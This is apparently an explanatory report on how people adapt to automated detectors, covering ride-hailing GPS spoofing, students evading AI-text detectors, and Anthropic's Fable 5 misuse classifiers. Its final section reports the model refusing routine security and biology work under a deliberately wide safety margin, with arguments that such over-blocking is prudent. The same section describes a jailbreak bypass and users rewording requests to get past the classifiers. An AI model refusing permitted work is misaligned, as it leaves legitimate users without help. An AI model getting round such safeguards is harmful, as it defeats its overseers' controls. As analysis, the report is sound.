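| Waiting in shelter nearby | A steady position close to the true one | Whether the driver reached the pickup about as quickly as expected | Drivers who wait at the real spot |
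| Appearing at work while at home | A normal working day | Whether the driver completed any orders | The company, if it pays a bonus, and drivers who were really working |
| Fictitious trip | A believable route | Whether the same few accounts keep booking each other | The company, and drivers who receive stray orders |

Another clue is the number of accounts on one phone. Uber said in 2017 that it had begun identifying individual phones because drivers in places such as China were earning bonuses by requesting rides from fake accounts on stolen phones (Lui, 2017). Dozens of accounts on one phone are hard to explain innocently, but two may belong to a couple like Ms W and her husband, who were breaking a rule but not inventing journeys.

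The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common faking is. If a detector caught 95% of fake rides and wrongly flagged 0.5% of real ones, about 98% of its flags would be correct where one ride in five was fake, as in Grab's highest estimate, but only about 16% where one in a thousand was. Indonesian companies in 2018 therefore had more reason to act on a flag than a company in a city where faking is rare, even if both used the same software.

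### Drivers who say they changed nothing

There is less public evidence about wrongly flagged locations than about tuyul apps or gangs. IP Carrier's *Who Knew GPS Spoofing was a Thing for Uber and Lyft?* (2025), a post on a personal blog, argues that tunnels, trees and tall buildings distort locations often enough for companies to remove some honest drivers by mistake. The post infers this from how the technology works and describes no particular driver. This is still a good inference, given how many trips these companies check.

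Better-documented mistakes show that honest drivers do lose their accounts over supposed fraud. Uber removed Aiesha Knowles, a driver in the Chicago area, for "fake documentation", though the document was a genuine temporary licence that she had downloaded from the state's website. ABC7 Chicago took up her case, and Uber told the station that AI was not to blame (*Uber deactivation blunder*). In June 2026 several more drivers who said Uber had wrongly removed them got their accounts back after they approached the station (*More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints*, 2026). These drivers may not be typical, because a television station is likely to choose the most convincing complaints.

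Knowles could point to a licence that the state could confirm, but a driver whose phone briefly reported the wrong street has no comparable evidence. The faulty reading is in the company's records, the satellite signals are gone, and the phone may work perfectly the next day. Dashboard camera footage showing the time and the road ahead might help, and Uber (2025) invites drivers to submit video or audio when they ask for a review. But the driver needs to have been filming already and to know which moment Uber found suspicious.

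Uber also has a reasonable case. In *Understanding why drivers lose account access*, it calls its reviews "human-led" and says that drivers don't often lose access. But ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly $1 billion in August 2026 over automated suspensions, some of them permanent and without human review. Drivers who think Uber has made an error can appeal under its *Fraudulent Use Policy*, and Uber typically takes up to seven business days to decide. Seven business days is at least nine calendar days, a long time for someone who lives on each week's fares.

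Uber also often warns drivers before removing them. At Seattle–Tacoma airport, it introduced a series of notices for drivers suspected of fraud, which can include manipulating GPS or disabling location. A driver who continues after a final notice can lose their account. This is fair to drivers who have been faking their place in the queue, because they can stop. But a driver with a faulty phone, or one who waits beside the same tall building each day, may keep being flagged without doing anything wrong. Repeated flags make that driver look defiant when they may only repeat the first mistake. They are much stronger evidence of faking if they continue after the driver has changed phones or waited somewhere else.

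### Gojek's warnings and the feature it took from drivers

Gojek's first response was mild. In April 2018 it launched a tool that detected fake GPS apps and warned the driver with a pop-up message. The warning delayed wrongly flagged drivers by only a few seconds, and it showed drivers who did have such an app that Gojek had detected it. Gojek was harsher about false orders, telling the South China Morning Post that by June it had sanctioned "hundreds of thousands" of drivers and customers for their part in them. It published no figure for how many it had sanctioned by mistake. Yoesrandewanto, the driver with the locomotive, welcomed the tighter security and said he was getting fewer false orders. Grab, which had set up a scheme for reporting cheats, claimed to have cut fraud by 80% in a year.

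In 2019 Gojek ran a campaign against tuyul apps, telling drivers it had caught with one to uninstall it. Those who had not done so after seven days would lose their bonuses, and after another 21 days Gojek would end their contracts. These stages suit the offence better than Uber's airport notices, since a driver can uninstall an app and Gojek can check. They work less well for a driver Gojek has wrongly flagged, who has no app to uninstall.

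The campaign didn't end the practice. By 2022 Gojek was suspending drivers it caught, developers were hiding their apps better, and Gojek was building better trackers in response. Amalinda Savirani called this an "app war". Gojek could reasonably argue that it can't ignore the apps, because fraudsters benefit from them too, even if many users only want to stay out of the rain.

Gojek also copied some of the developers' features. Drivers had built a tool that accepted jobs automatically, so they didn't have to watch and tap the screen, and Gojek added this function to its own app as "autobid". For a time it also let drivers filter orders by type, as some tuyul apps did, but drivers told Qadri that it withdrew the filter when too many of them used it to pick particular kinds of job. Allowing automatic acceptance but not filtering seems defensible. Customers benefit when a driver accepts quickly,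 but if most drivers filter out long or awkward jobs, the customers who need those jobs done will wait. However, the South China Morning Post describes the false requests as "auto-bid" orders, and automatic acceptance probably made them worse for honest drivers, who would discover a false request, such as the one involving the locomotive, only after accepting it.

When Gojek took over drivers' inventions, it gained the power to decide how drivers used them and for how long. But a driver who accepts jobs automatically through the official app no longer looks like a cheat. Gojek could adopt some of the other tools just as easily. Larger text harms nobody, and once Gojek provides it, drivers have one less innocent reason to run a modified app. Gojek has also begun sending staff to drivers' roadside meeting places to ask what they think of planned changes. The American company Lyft has taken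 a harder line on unofficial tools. It formally warned drivers it had detected using outside apps and threatened to remove them, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Lyft Threatens Driver Deactivation Over Third-Party Earnings Apps*.

### Women drivers

Rules that are awkward for most drivers can be harder on women, who made up an estimated 2.4% of Indonesia's ride-hailing drivers in 2019. For *Algorithmic and Gender-Specific Challenges of Gig Work in the Indonesian Ride-Hailing Industry*, Yudiani, Naseem and Dillahunt (2026) interviewed 16 of these women in and around Jakarta. Customers often cancelled when they found that the driver was a woman. The women believed that these cancellations would bring them fewer orders, especially if the customer chose a reason that blamed the driver. So some messaged each customer first to explain that they were women and already on their way. They thought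 that customers who still cancelled would then be more likely to choose a harmless reason.

They did something similar when a trip felt unsafe, such as a long journey at night. Because they believed that the software punished drivers who cancelled, they apologised and asked the customer to cancel instead. Some also asked the customer not to give the driver's request as the reason. This makes the company's records less accurate, and a detector could easily mistake it for fraud. In Malaysia, some drivers persuade passengers to cancel and pay in cash, which deprives the company of its commission. In both cases the records show a conversation followed by a cancellation, but location data could help the honest driver, because the driver's phone travels to the passenger's destination only after a cash deal.

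Many of the women also struggled to keep regular hours. Company staff had repeatedly told drivers at local meetings that consistent hours brought more orders. One mother switched on the app even when her child was ill, and completed a few trips so that the day would count as active. A man in Yogyakarta could achieve much the same from home with a tuyul app. The mother did real work for real customers, but the reward for consistency put heavy pressure on her to drive while her child was ill.

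Women drivers rely on each other for advice and safety. At one shelter Qadri visited, a senior woman driver was explaining how to recover a lost account. All 16 women Yudiani and colleagues interviewed belonged to a driver community, and two shared their live location with their community when they had to make trips at night. Their study is small and preliminary, and its account of the software rests on what the drivers believed.

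Most of the women thought Grab supported them better than Gojek did. Grab lets women drivers ask for priority matching with women customers, although they may still get men at busy times. One Gojek driver had suggested the same option to company representatives at a local meeting, but had seen no sign that they would adopt it. On Gojek, a woman who doesn't want to drive an unknown man across the city at night has to cancel and risk the penalty, or persuade him to cancel.

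## Students who disguise their own writing from AI detectors

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text, and they can flag an essay that a student wrote unaided. The student then has little evidence to offer in response. In a 2025 survey cited by Fortune (2026), 43% of American public school teachers in grades six to twelve said they used such tools regularly. A plagiarism checker can show a teacher the page that a student copied. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) points out that an AI-text detector has no such page to show, so nobody can check its result against a source.

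### How the detectors work

The older kind of detector measures how predictable a text is. A language model estimates how likely each word was, given the words before it. Perplexity, the usual summary of these estimates, is the inverse of their geometric mean. If the model gave three words probabilities of a half, a quarter and an eighth, the perplexity is 4, as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity. Some detectors also measure burstiness, the variation in sentence length and structure, which tends to be low in AI text.

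Plenty of human writing is predictable too. People writing in a second language rely on the words they know best, and schools teach children to open paragraphs with "On the other hand" and close essays with "In conclusion".

Most newer detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on texts by people and by AI models to distinguish the two. The developers of Pangram, a leading commercial detector, pair human texts with closely matching AI ones so that the network can't separate them by subject. They also look for human texts that the network misclassifies and train it again on those.

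Outsiders can't always tell which method a detector uses. Epoch AI, a research group, says the popular detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) calls it a neural classifier. So students' beliefs about detectors are mostly folk theory. A Wall Street Journal column republished by To Vima lists supposed warning signs such as em dashes, long sentences and the word "delve".

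### The 2023 figures and the current ones

The best-known evidence against AI detectors is now dated. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

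Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to rewrite the TOEFL essays with a native speaker's vocabulary, and the detectors' error rate fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the error rate on those rose to 57%. This was good evidence that the detectors were reacting to plain wording, but the sample was small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

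People still quote the 61% figure as if it described today's software. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) used the study in August, and *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) repeated the figure in Newsweek in November.

The leading commercial detectors now do far better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested them on pre-2020 reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés. Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions on passages by well-known bloggers, short-story writers and scientists. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of academic articles. The study closest to student work is *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which covers applications to an American master's programme in public policy,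 including three years of essays that predate ChatGPT.

| Evaluation | Human writing tested | Wrongly flagged by Pangram | By GPTZero | By Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0–0.8%, depending on genre | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by 99 authors | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
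| Isley and colleagues | Applicants with at least five essays each | 0.3% of applicants | 0.8% of applicants | Not tested |

Isley and colleagues also found no sign that the detectors made more mistakes with international applicants or with people who had taken an English test. This is the most direct answer to the 2023 study, though applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many undergraduates do. The low error rates also depend on counting only clear "AI" verdicts. Both detectors can also label a text "mixed", and a teacher who treats that label as proof of cheating will accuse many more innocent students.

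Free detectors can be much worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available ones on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. One flagged all of them and another almost none. (One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.)

If 20,000 students each submit 40 assignments over a degree, a detector that wrongly flags one in 5,000 will produce 160 false accusations. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that rate for the detector Pangram, tested on 5,000 human-written abstracts. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a limit that Jabarian and Imas call stringent, there would be 4,000 false accusations. Although it wouldn't help the students who are falsely accused, most flags would still be right, because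 AI-written coursework is far more common than attackers are in the invented AI service, where they are one in 10,000.

### Writing that a chatbot has only polished

Most of the trouble with good detectors now comes from text that is partly AI-written. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to improve the prose of older and recent abstracts. The detector Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

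Karr and colleagues use these rewrites to represent the help that many universities allow, and so they describe the flags as punishing honest editing. This goes a little far, since they told the model to make the prose sound more human, not just to correct the grammar. The detectors correctly flagged wording that a model had changed. But a score can't show who came up with the ideas, and a student who asks a chatbot to tidy up a finished argument may get much the same score as one who asks it to invent the argument.

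Students often don't know how much AI help is allowed. Rules can differ between teachers in the same school, and Fortune (2025) reports that students avoid asking because admitting to any AI use could mark them as cheats. Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, went on academic probation in 2023 after using Grammarly, which she says she used only to check spelling and punctuation.

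### What students do about it

Miles Pulvers, a student at Northeastern University, told the Wall Street Journal that he never uses AI to write essays but puts every one through a detector before he submits it. If the detector flags a passage, he rewrites it and tests again until the score is low.

NBC News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI* describes students who change their own writing to avoid being flagged. Aldan Creo, a Spanish graduate student in California who studies AI detection, had to defend a report after a teaching assistant accused him of using AI. His grade was eventually corrected. He now sometimes leaves in misspelled words or Spanish sentence structures that are incorrect in English. Brittany Carr, a student at Liberty University in Virginia, failed three assignments because of a detector. She showed her revision history, including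 a first draft in a notebook, but the school still told her to take a class on integrity and sign an apology. After that, she changed every passage that Grammarly's detector highlighted. "I'm writing just so that I don't flag those AI detectors," she said. She has since left the university, which doesn't comment on individual students but says it gives everyone an exhaustive process.

If the students' accounts are true, these disguises are adaptations rather than attacks. The students want a fair mark for their own work, which is what marking is meant to give them, and a deliberate misspelling harms only the writer. But it does make the essay worse, and a writing course should not lead students to write worse on purpose.

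Rewriting may not help much. In 2023, simpler words made a false flag more likely. In Karr and colleagues' tests, long words and academic vocabulary went with higher scores, but those tests mixed human and AI text, so they can't show what triggers a detector on a student's own prose. Park and colleagues found that the same professional editing lowered false flags from 17% to 8% on one detector and raised them from 25% to 32% on another. Students usually don't know which detector their teacher uses. Claire Krieger of Fordham University checked a paper with one tool, and her professor's tool then flagged a sentence that hers had passed.

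Some students pay for a humanizer, a tool that rewrites text so that detectors classify it as human. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through one called Undetectable AI, after which Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than 4% of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against a different humanizer, so the result depends on the tool and the date. Undetectable AI and its competitor QuillBot each offer both a detector and a humanizer, so they have an interest in reporting a risk, as do the makers of the word checkers that Chinese film narrators use.

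### How many are hiding cheating

Students who cheat use the same methods. Leticia Villaseñor, a history teacher in Los Angeles, told the Wall Street Journal that students have AI write their essays and then use detectors to make the essays sound human. Someone who saw only the checks and rewrites could not tell these students from Pulvers.

No published survey appears to have counted how many students disguise their own writing and how many disguise a chatbot's. The figures that do exist measure other things:

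- NBC News cites a count of 33.9 million visits to 43 humanizer sites in October 2025. One person can make many visits, and the count says nothing about who wrote the text.
- Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, polled 1,054 British undergraduates. Of these, 12% had put AI text directly into assessed work, up from 3% two years earlier, and 17% had generated text and then edited it with a digital tool. That tool might be a humanizer or a spelling checker.
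- In the same survey, 42% said the fear of an accusation put them off using AI, according to The Star's *AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests* (2026).
- In a YouGov poll, three-quarters of British students who use AI felt stressed about a wrongful flag, as Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports. A company that sells student support paid for the poll.

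Fear of a false accusation is common, even among people with nothing to hide. One student in the British survey, quoted by The Decoder, worried constantly about being flagged despite never having used AI. But students who are afraid don't necessarily buy humanizers. Since the best detectors rarely flag honest essays, it would be a little surprising if honest students made up most of the humanizers' customers. They might still be a large minority, because many students check their work with weaker detectors that raise far more false alarms. Humanizer companies could roughly estimate the share of honest customers by running a good detector on the text that customers paste in, but they have little reason to publish the result.

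### What Turnitin's humanizer detection can show

Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism, added detection of humanizers, which it calls "AI bypassers", on 27 August 2025. The company said in its launch post that the software could now identify text altered by a bypasser, and that this would deter misconduct. The feature works only in English, and customers who already had AI detection got it automatically. Turnitin argues that humanizers move students from using AI to concealing it, according to Campus Technology's *New Turnitin Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025). Its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, told NBC News that humanizer companies' "sole goal is to really help students cheat".

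Even if Turnitin never made a mistake in identifying humanized text, it couldn't show whether a student wrote the original. Suppose Ana writes an essay, a free detector wrongly flags it, and she puts it through a humanizer. Ben asks a chatbot for an essay and puts that through the same humanizer. Turnitin correctly identifies both essays as humanized, but it has only the humanizer's output, and the two cases differ only in who wrote the original.

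Using the humanizer has left Ana worse off. Her first draft contained no AI writing, but the humanizer is an AI tool and has reworded it, so if her university bans AI rewriting, she has broken the rule while trying to avoid being accused of breaking it. Liang and colleagues noted in 2023 that non-native speakers might need AI tools to avoid being taken for AI. A university can reasonably tell Ana not to do it again, but it shouldn't treat her as it treats Ben. If she kept her first draft, the university can use it to check whether her case is like his.

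A teacher may not know that a humanizer is the issue. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025) told staff that the new feature would not change the look of Turnitin's report or its highlighting.

### Why universities want detectors

Students' use of AI to write essays is a serious problem for universities. In a College Board survey (2026) of more than 3,000 American faculty, 74% said that students were doing this. Research published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE found that students could use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard, sometimes in minutes (reported by Goldbach). Of the applicants Isley and colleagues studied in 2025, 56% submitted at least one essay probably written mainly by AI, although all of them had signed a statement that they hadn't used it. Students who do their own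 work lose out if a chatbot's essay gets a better mark.

Giving up detectors also wouldn't stop teachers from suspecting people of using AI. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero classed about a third as human. The officers did better than chance but much worse than good software, and they gave lower ratings to essays they suspected. Applicants can't appeal a suspicion that nobody has written down. This seems the best argument for detectors, and critics who quote the 2023 figures rarely address it.

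A good detector can arguably help teachers decide which students to talk to. Turnitin and GPTZero tell teachers not to punish students on a score alone, and the University at Buffalo requires further evidence before an instructor can report anyone. Brown University warns its staff that a detector can't determine how a student used AI. The University of Waterloo in Canada switched off Turnitin's AI detection in September 2025, citing unreliability and bias against non-native speakers (*Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin*, 2025). Most of the research Waterloo relied on dates from 2023 and 2024.

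### Draft histories and oral questions

A drafting record is better evidence than any detector score because it shows how the essay was written. Google Docs and Microsoft Word keep a revision history, and one of Villaseñor's students said that a friend had cleared himself by showing his. Grammarly's Authorship tool records which passages a student typed, pasted or generated with AI. Students created as many as 5 million Authorship reports in a year, though they didn't submit most of them. Turnitin sells a controlled writing environment called Clarity.

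Cheats can fake a writing record by copying a chatbot's answer by hand or by using one of the humanizers that type out a finished text bit by bit. A convincing history full of false starts and moved paragraphs takes more work to fake, but a student who plans carefully and then writes straight through will also have few of these changes to show. So a good record should count strongly in a student's favour, but not having one should be only weak evidence of cheating. Yet some schools require accused students to produce drafts or version histories to avoid failing, according to a lawyer who represents such students (ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*). A student who learns of this requirement only after being accused can't go back and record the work. Asking everyone for drafts from the start of a course is fairer, though it means more surveillance of people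 who have done nothing wrong.

The other common alternative is to ask the student about the essay. Krieger settled her case by meeting her professor, and Goldbach wants universities to make students defend their work routinely. Ten minutes each for 150 students comes to 25 hours, and Morgan Sanchez, a sociologist at San José State University, told NBC News that even the conversations after a flag are unpaid extra labour. Talking only to flagged students takes much less time, and an honest student loses ten minutes instead of a grade, provided the teacher hasn't already decided.

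An oral examination tests whether students understand what they submitted, which isn't quite the same as whether they wrote it. Someone who can explain and defend every step of an argument may still have used a chatbot for the wording. This matters a great deal in a writing course, though it may hardly matter in a history course. Nervous students and those who speak English less well than they write it may also do badly when questioned about work that is entirely their own.

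Tricia Bertram Gallant, who runs the academic integrity office at the University of California San Diego, tells faculty not to bother banning AI in unsupervised work or trying to prove that a student used it. Villaseñor has moved as much writing as she can into the classroom. Her students have no reason to disguise what they write there, but they can't research and write a dissertation during a history class.

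## Security and biology researchers blocked by AI misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answers, for dangerous content. It works during the conversation and can stop an answer before anyone reads it. Security engineers and biologists have particular trouble with these classifiers, because much of what they need to know to protect computers and treat diseases would also help someone attack or spread them. AI companies call such knowledge dual-use.

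Suppose an engineer at a small bank pastes the code for its login page into a chatbot and asks whether a stranger could get past it. A thief who has stolen the code could ask the same question in the same words. A correct answer would identify weaknesses that the engineer could fix or the thief could exploit. A classifier that checks only the request must either allow both or block both.

The best-documented example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Its predecessor was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had given it only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the new model in two forms. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into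 a rival one. The selected defenders and software providers received Mythos 5, which doesn't have the cybersecurity safeguards.

### The safety margin

Anthropic built its biology classifier by writing rules about what to allow and block, developing training data from them, and training the classifier on that data. The company also has to choose how dangerous a request must look before Fable stops answering.

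Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the safety margin. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests, and users can get past them with a jailbreak, an unusual way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards. Without the margin, every small miss would let a dangerous request through, but with it, most requests that narrowly get through are harmless. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate people.

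A wide margin can make sense even if nearly everyone it stops is innocent. Suppose that letting one attack through is as bad as wrongly blocking 1,000 harmless requests. The company should then block any request with more than about one chance in 1,000 of being hostile, even though about 999 of every 1,000 requests at that limit are harmless. A wider margin is easier to justify when the model is more capable, because a missed attack is then worse, or when each wrong block is less of a nuisance.

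Anthropic reduced the nuisance with a fallback. When a classifier fires in one of Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable, and Anthropic says it always tells the user. How much the user loses depends on the task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch newsletter, reports that Fable scored only 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 on an index of economically useful tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. Developers who connected their own software to Fable got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback.

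### Who the classifiers stop

Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but the burden can fall heavily on a few people. If security and biology specialists accounted for 4% of sessions and the classifiers fired in every one of them, the overall figure could still be under 5%.

Independent tests suggest that the burden was concentrated in certain subjects. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took Fable from second place to 94th. Vals AI also reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. These results fit what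 security researchers were saying, although test questions are not a sample of what people ask at work.

TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quotes IBM researcher Valentina Palmiotti, who said Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Another researcher complained that asking for a code review set off the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable had passed his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8.

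Matt Suiche, who works at a security startup, found that asking for secure code was enough to get the weaker model. He guessed that the classifier looked for keywords. This folk theory is probably wrong, since Anthropic describes a trained model that distinguishes between kinds of use. But a trained classifier with a very wide margin can look like a keyword list from outside, and anyone who believes it is one has a reason to avoid security terms, much as video creators avoid the word "sex". Fable's notice didn't help, because it said the safeguards had flagged the user's message "for cybersecurity or biology topics" without specifying which.

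Suiche still thought Anthropic's caution was understandable. He said it was better to catch too many people at first and relax the rules later. If attackers are as rare as they are in the hypothetical AI service, almost everyone caught this way is harmless.

### Four categories of cyber use

After the first complaints, Anthropic published a list of what it wants Fable's cyber classifiers to block. It sorts requests into four categories.

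| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its defences), writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other models can't | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
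| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, incident response, security news, taking malicious software apart to study it | Allow it |

Nearly everything the researchers complained about belongs in the last row. Palmiotti's blog post was presumably news or education, Suiche wanted secure code, and Lee was doing incident response. So Anthropic and its critics largely agree about what Fable should answer, but disagree about how many wrong blocks are acceptable in the meantime. An engineer who rewords a request for secure code until Fable answers is adapting, because Anthropic wants her to have the answer.

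Penetration testing is harder to categorise as adaptation or attack. Anthropic acknowledges that high-risk tasks are part of security professionals' daily work, and that they differ from crime in who does them and with whose permission. A classifier can't verify a claim of permission, so Anthropic tries to block everyone. A tester with a signed contract who gets past the block obtains something Fable's rules forbid, but the client has agreed to the test and nobody is worse off. It could still hurt others if the tester published the method and thieves copied it. Testers' organisations can instead apply to Anthropic for a version with fewer restrictions.

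Some work also falls into more than one category. Anthropic lists studying malicious software as benign but debugging it as prohibited, and an analyst who repairs a broken sample to study its behavior in a laboratory is doing both.

### A reported bypass and a stricter classifier

Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on 12 June. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, so could the country's adversaries. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both Fable and Mythos for everyone. Fable came back on 1 July.

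Anthropic's tests suggested that the bypass had exposed very little. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and at least eight models, including Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only requests within the safety margin, where Fable had been refusing routine defensive work.

Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion because its best product was out of service. But the comparison with other models is the right test, since an attacker gains nothing from tricking Fable into work that an unrestricted model will do on request. The officials argued about how easily an adversary could get in and didn't address what the adversary would obtain. In their defence, nobody could know on the first day whether a technique that reached the edge of the safeguards would also work further in.

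Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It admits that this classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If its account of the bypass is right, programmers are having more harmless requests flagged to block a technique that gave attackers nothing new. The freelance platform Rahman studied also responded to gaming with a change that made life harder for honest workers. The stricter classifier also gives more programmers a reason to reword their requests, so it produces more of the behaviour that alarmed people in June.

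### How serious is a jailbreak?

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests in the safety margin or the ambiguous area beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of them. Anthropic said in June that every reported jailbreak of Fable had been minor. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

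Anthropic then proposed a severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (for "Cyber Jailbreak Severity") to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things and adds up the scores:

- capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
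- breadth, meaning how many different attacks the same technique helps with
- ease of weaponisation, meaning how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Capability gain comes first because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0. A widely known prompt that reliably makes Fable repair insecure code would score highly for ease and discoverability, but its severity would still be zero because any programmer can get such repairs elsewhere. A bypass that reaches only the safety margin is therefore minor, however often it works. Assessors may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for instance if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

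Anthropic illustrates the point with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a very common piece of software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that made a model find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Assessors can use the scale without knowing why someone used a technique, which many other detectors have failed to determine. It is useful for deciding how urgently to fix a gap, but a low score doesn't show that the person who found the gap meant no harm, because an attacker's first successful attempt may well be minor too. The score also depends on what others have released. If another company publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable get a lower severity score, though the people whose computers are at risk are no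 safer.

Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how strongly to respond. Anthropic says the June bypass provided no new capability, so it would apparently have rated CJS-0. Unless a government insisted, a company following the scale would have had little reason to burden programmers to close the bypass.

### OpenAI's suspensions

An honest user whose request is blocked loses one answer, but OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can also suspend access altogether. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the safeguards for developers who build on the models it considers riskiest for cybersecurity. Software monitors their traffic for signs of suspicious activity, and if these exceed certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to the model while it reviews the case. OpenAI warns that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work because it is still calibrating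 the system. Developers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can ask for access back before a seven-day period ends.

Waiting for several signals should reduce mistakes, but by less than it would if the signals were independent. If each harmless request had an independent 1% chance of looking suspicious, three in a row would all look suspicious only once in a million times. But a penetration tester asks similar questions all day, so whatever made the first look suspicious will probably affect the rest. Similarly, a ride-hailing driver who waits beside the same tall building every day may keep getting the same location error.

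OpenAI's most drastic rule applies to companies that serve many people through one account. If a company attaches a separate identifier to each user, OpenAI can suspend only that user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. Suppose a company has 500 users, and each user's harmless requests have a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the threshold in a given week. The chance that at least one user crosses it that week is about 39%, and all 500 could then lose access. The real risk might be higher, because without identifiers OpenAI may combine harmless signals from different people.

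OpenAI has this rule because, if it can't tell users apart, it can't remove an attacker without removing everyone else. A company that knows about the remedy can easily add the identifiers, but its users can't, and they may never learn why the service stopped.

OpenAI also blocks individual requests from customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, sometimes partway through an answer. Anthropic requires all Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to test Fable on its private questions because of this requirement.

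### Biology, from a near-total block to a narrower one

Anthropic was even stricter about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. It believed that Fable could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and might give a weapons developer help unavailable elsewhere.

Medical research often requires dangerous material. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic tested the underlying model on a step in designing the modified viruses that deliver gene therapies, and the model did better than specialised protein models. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

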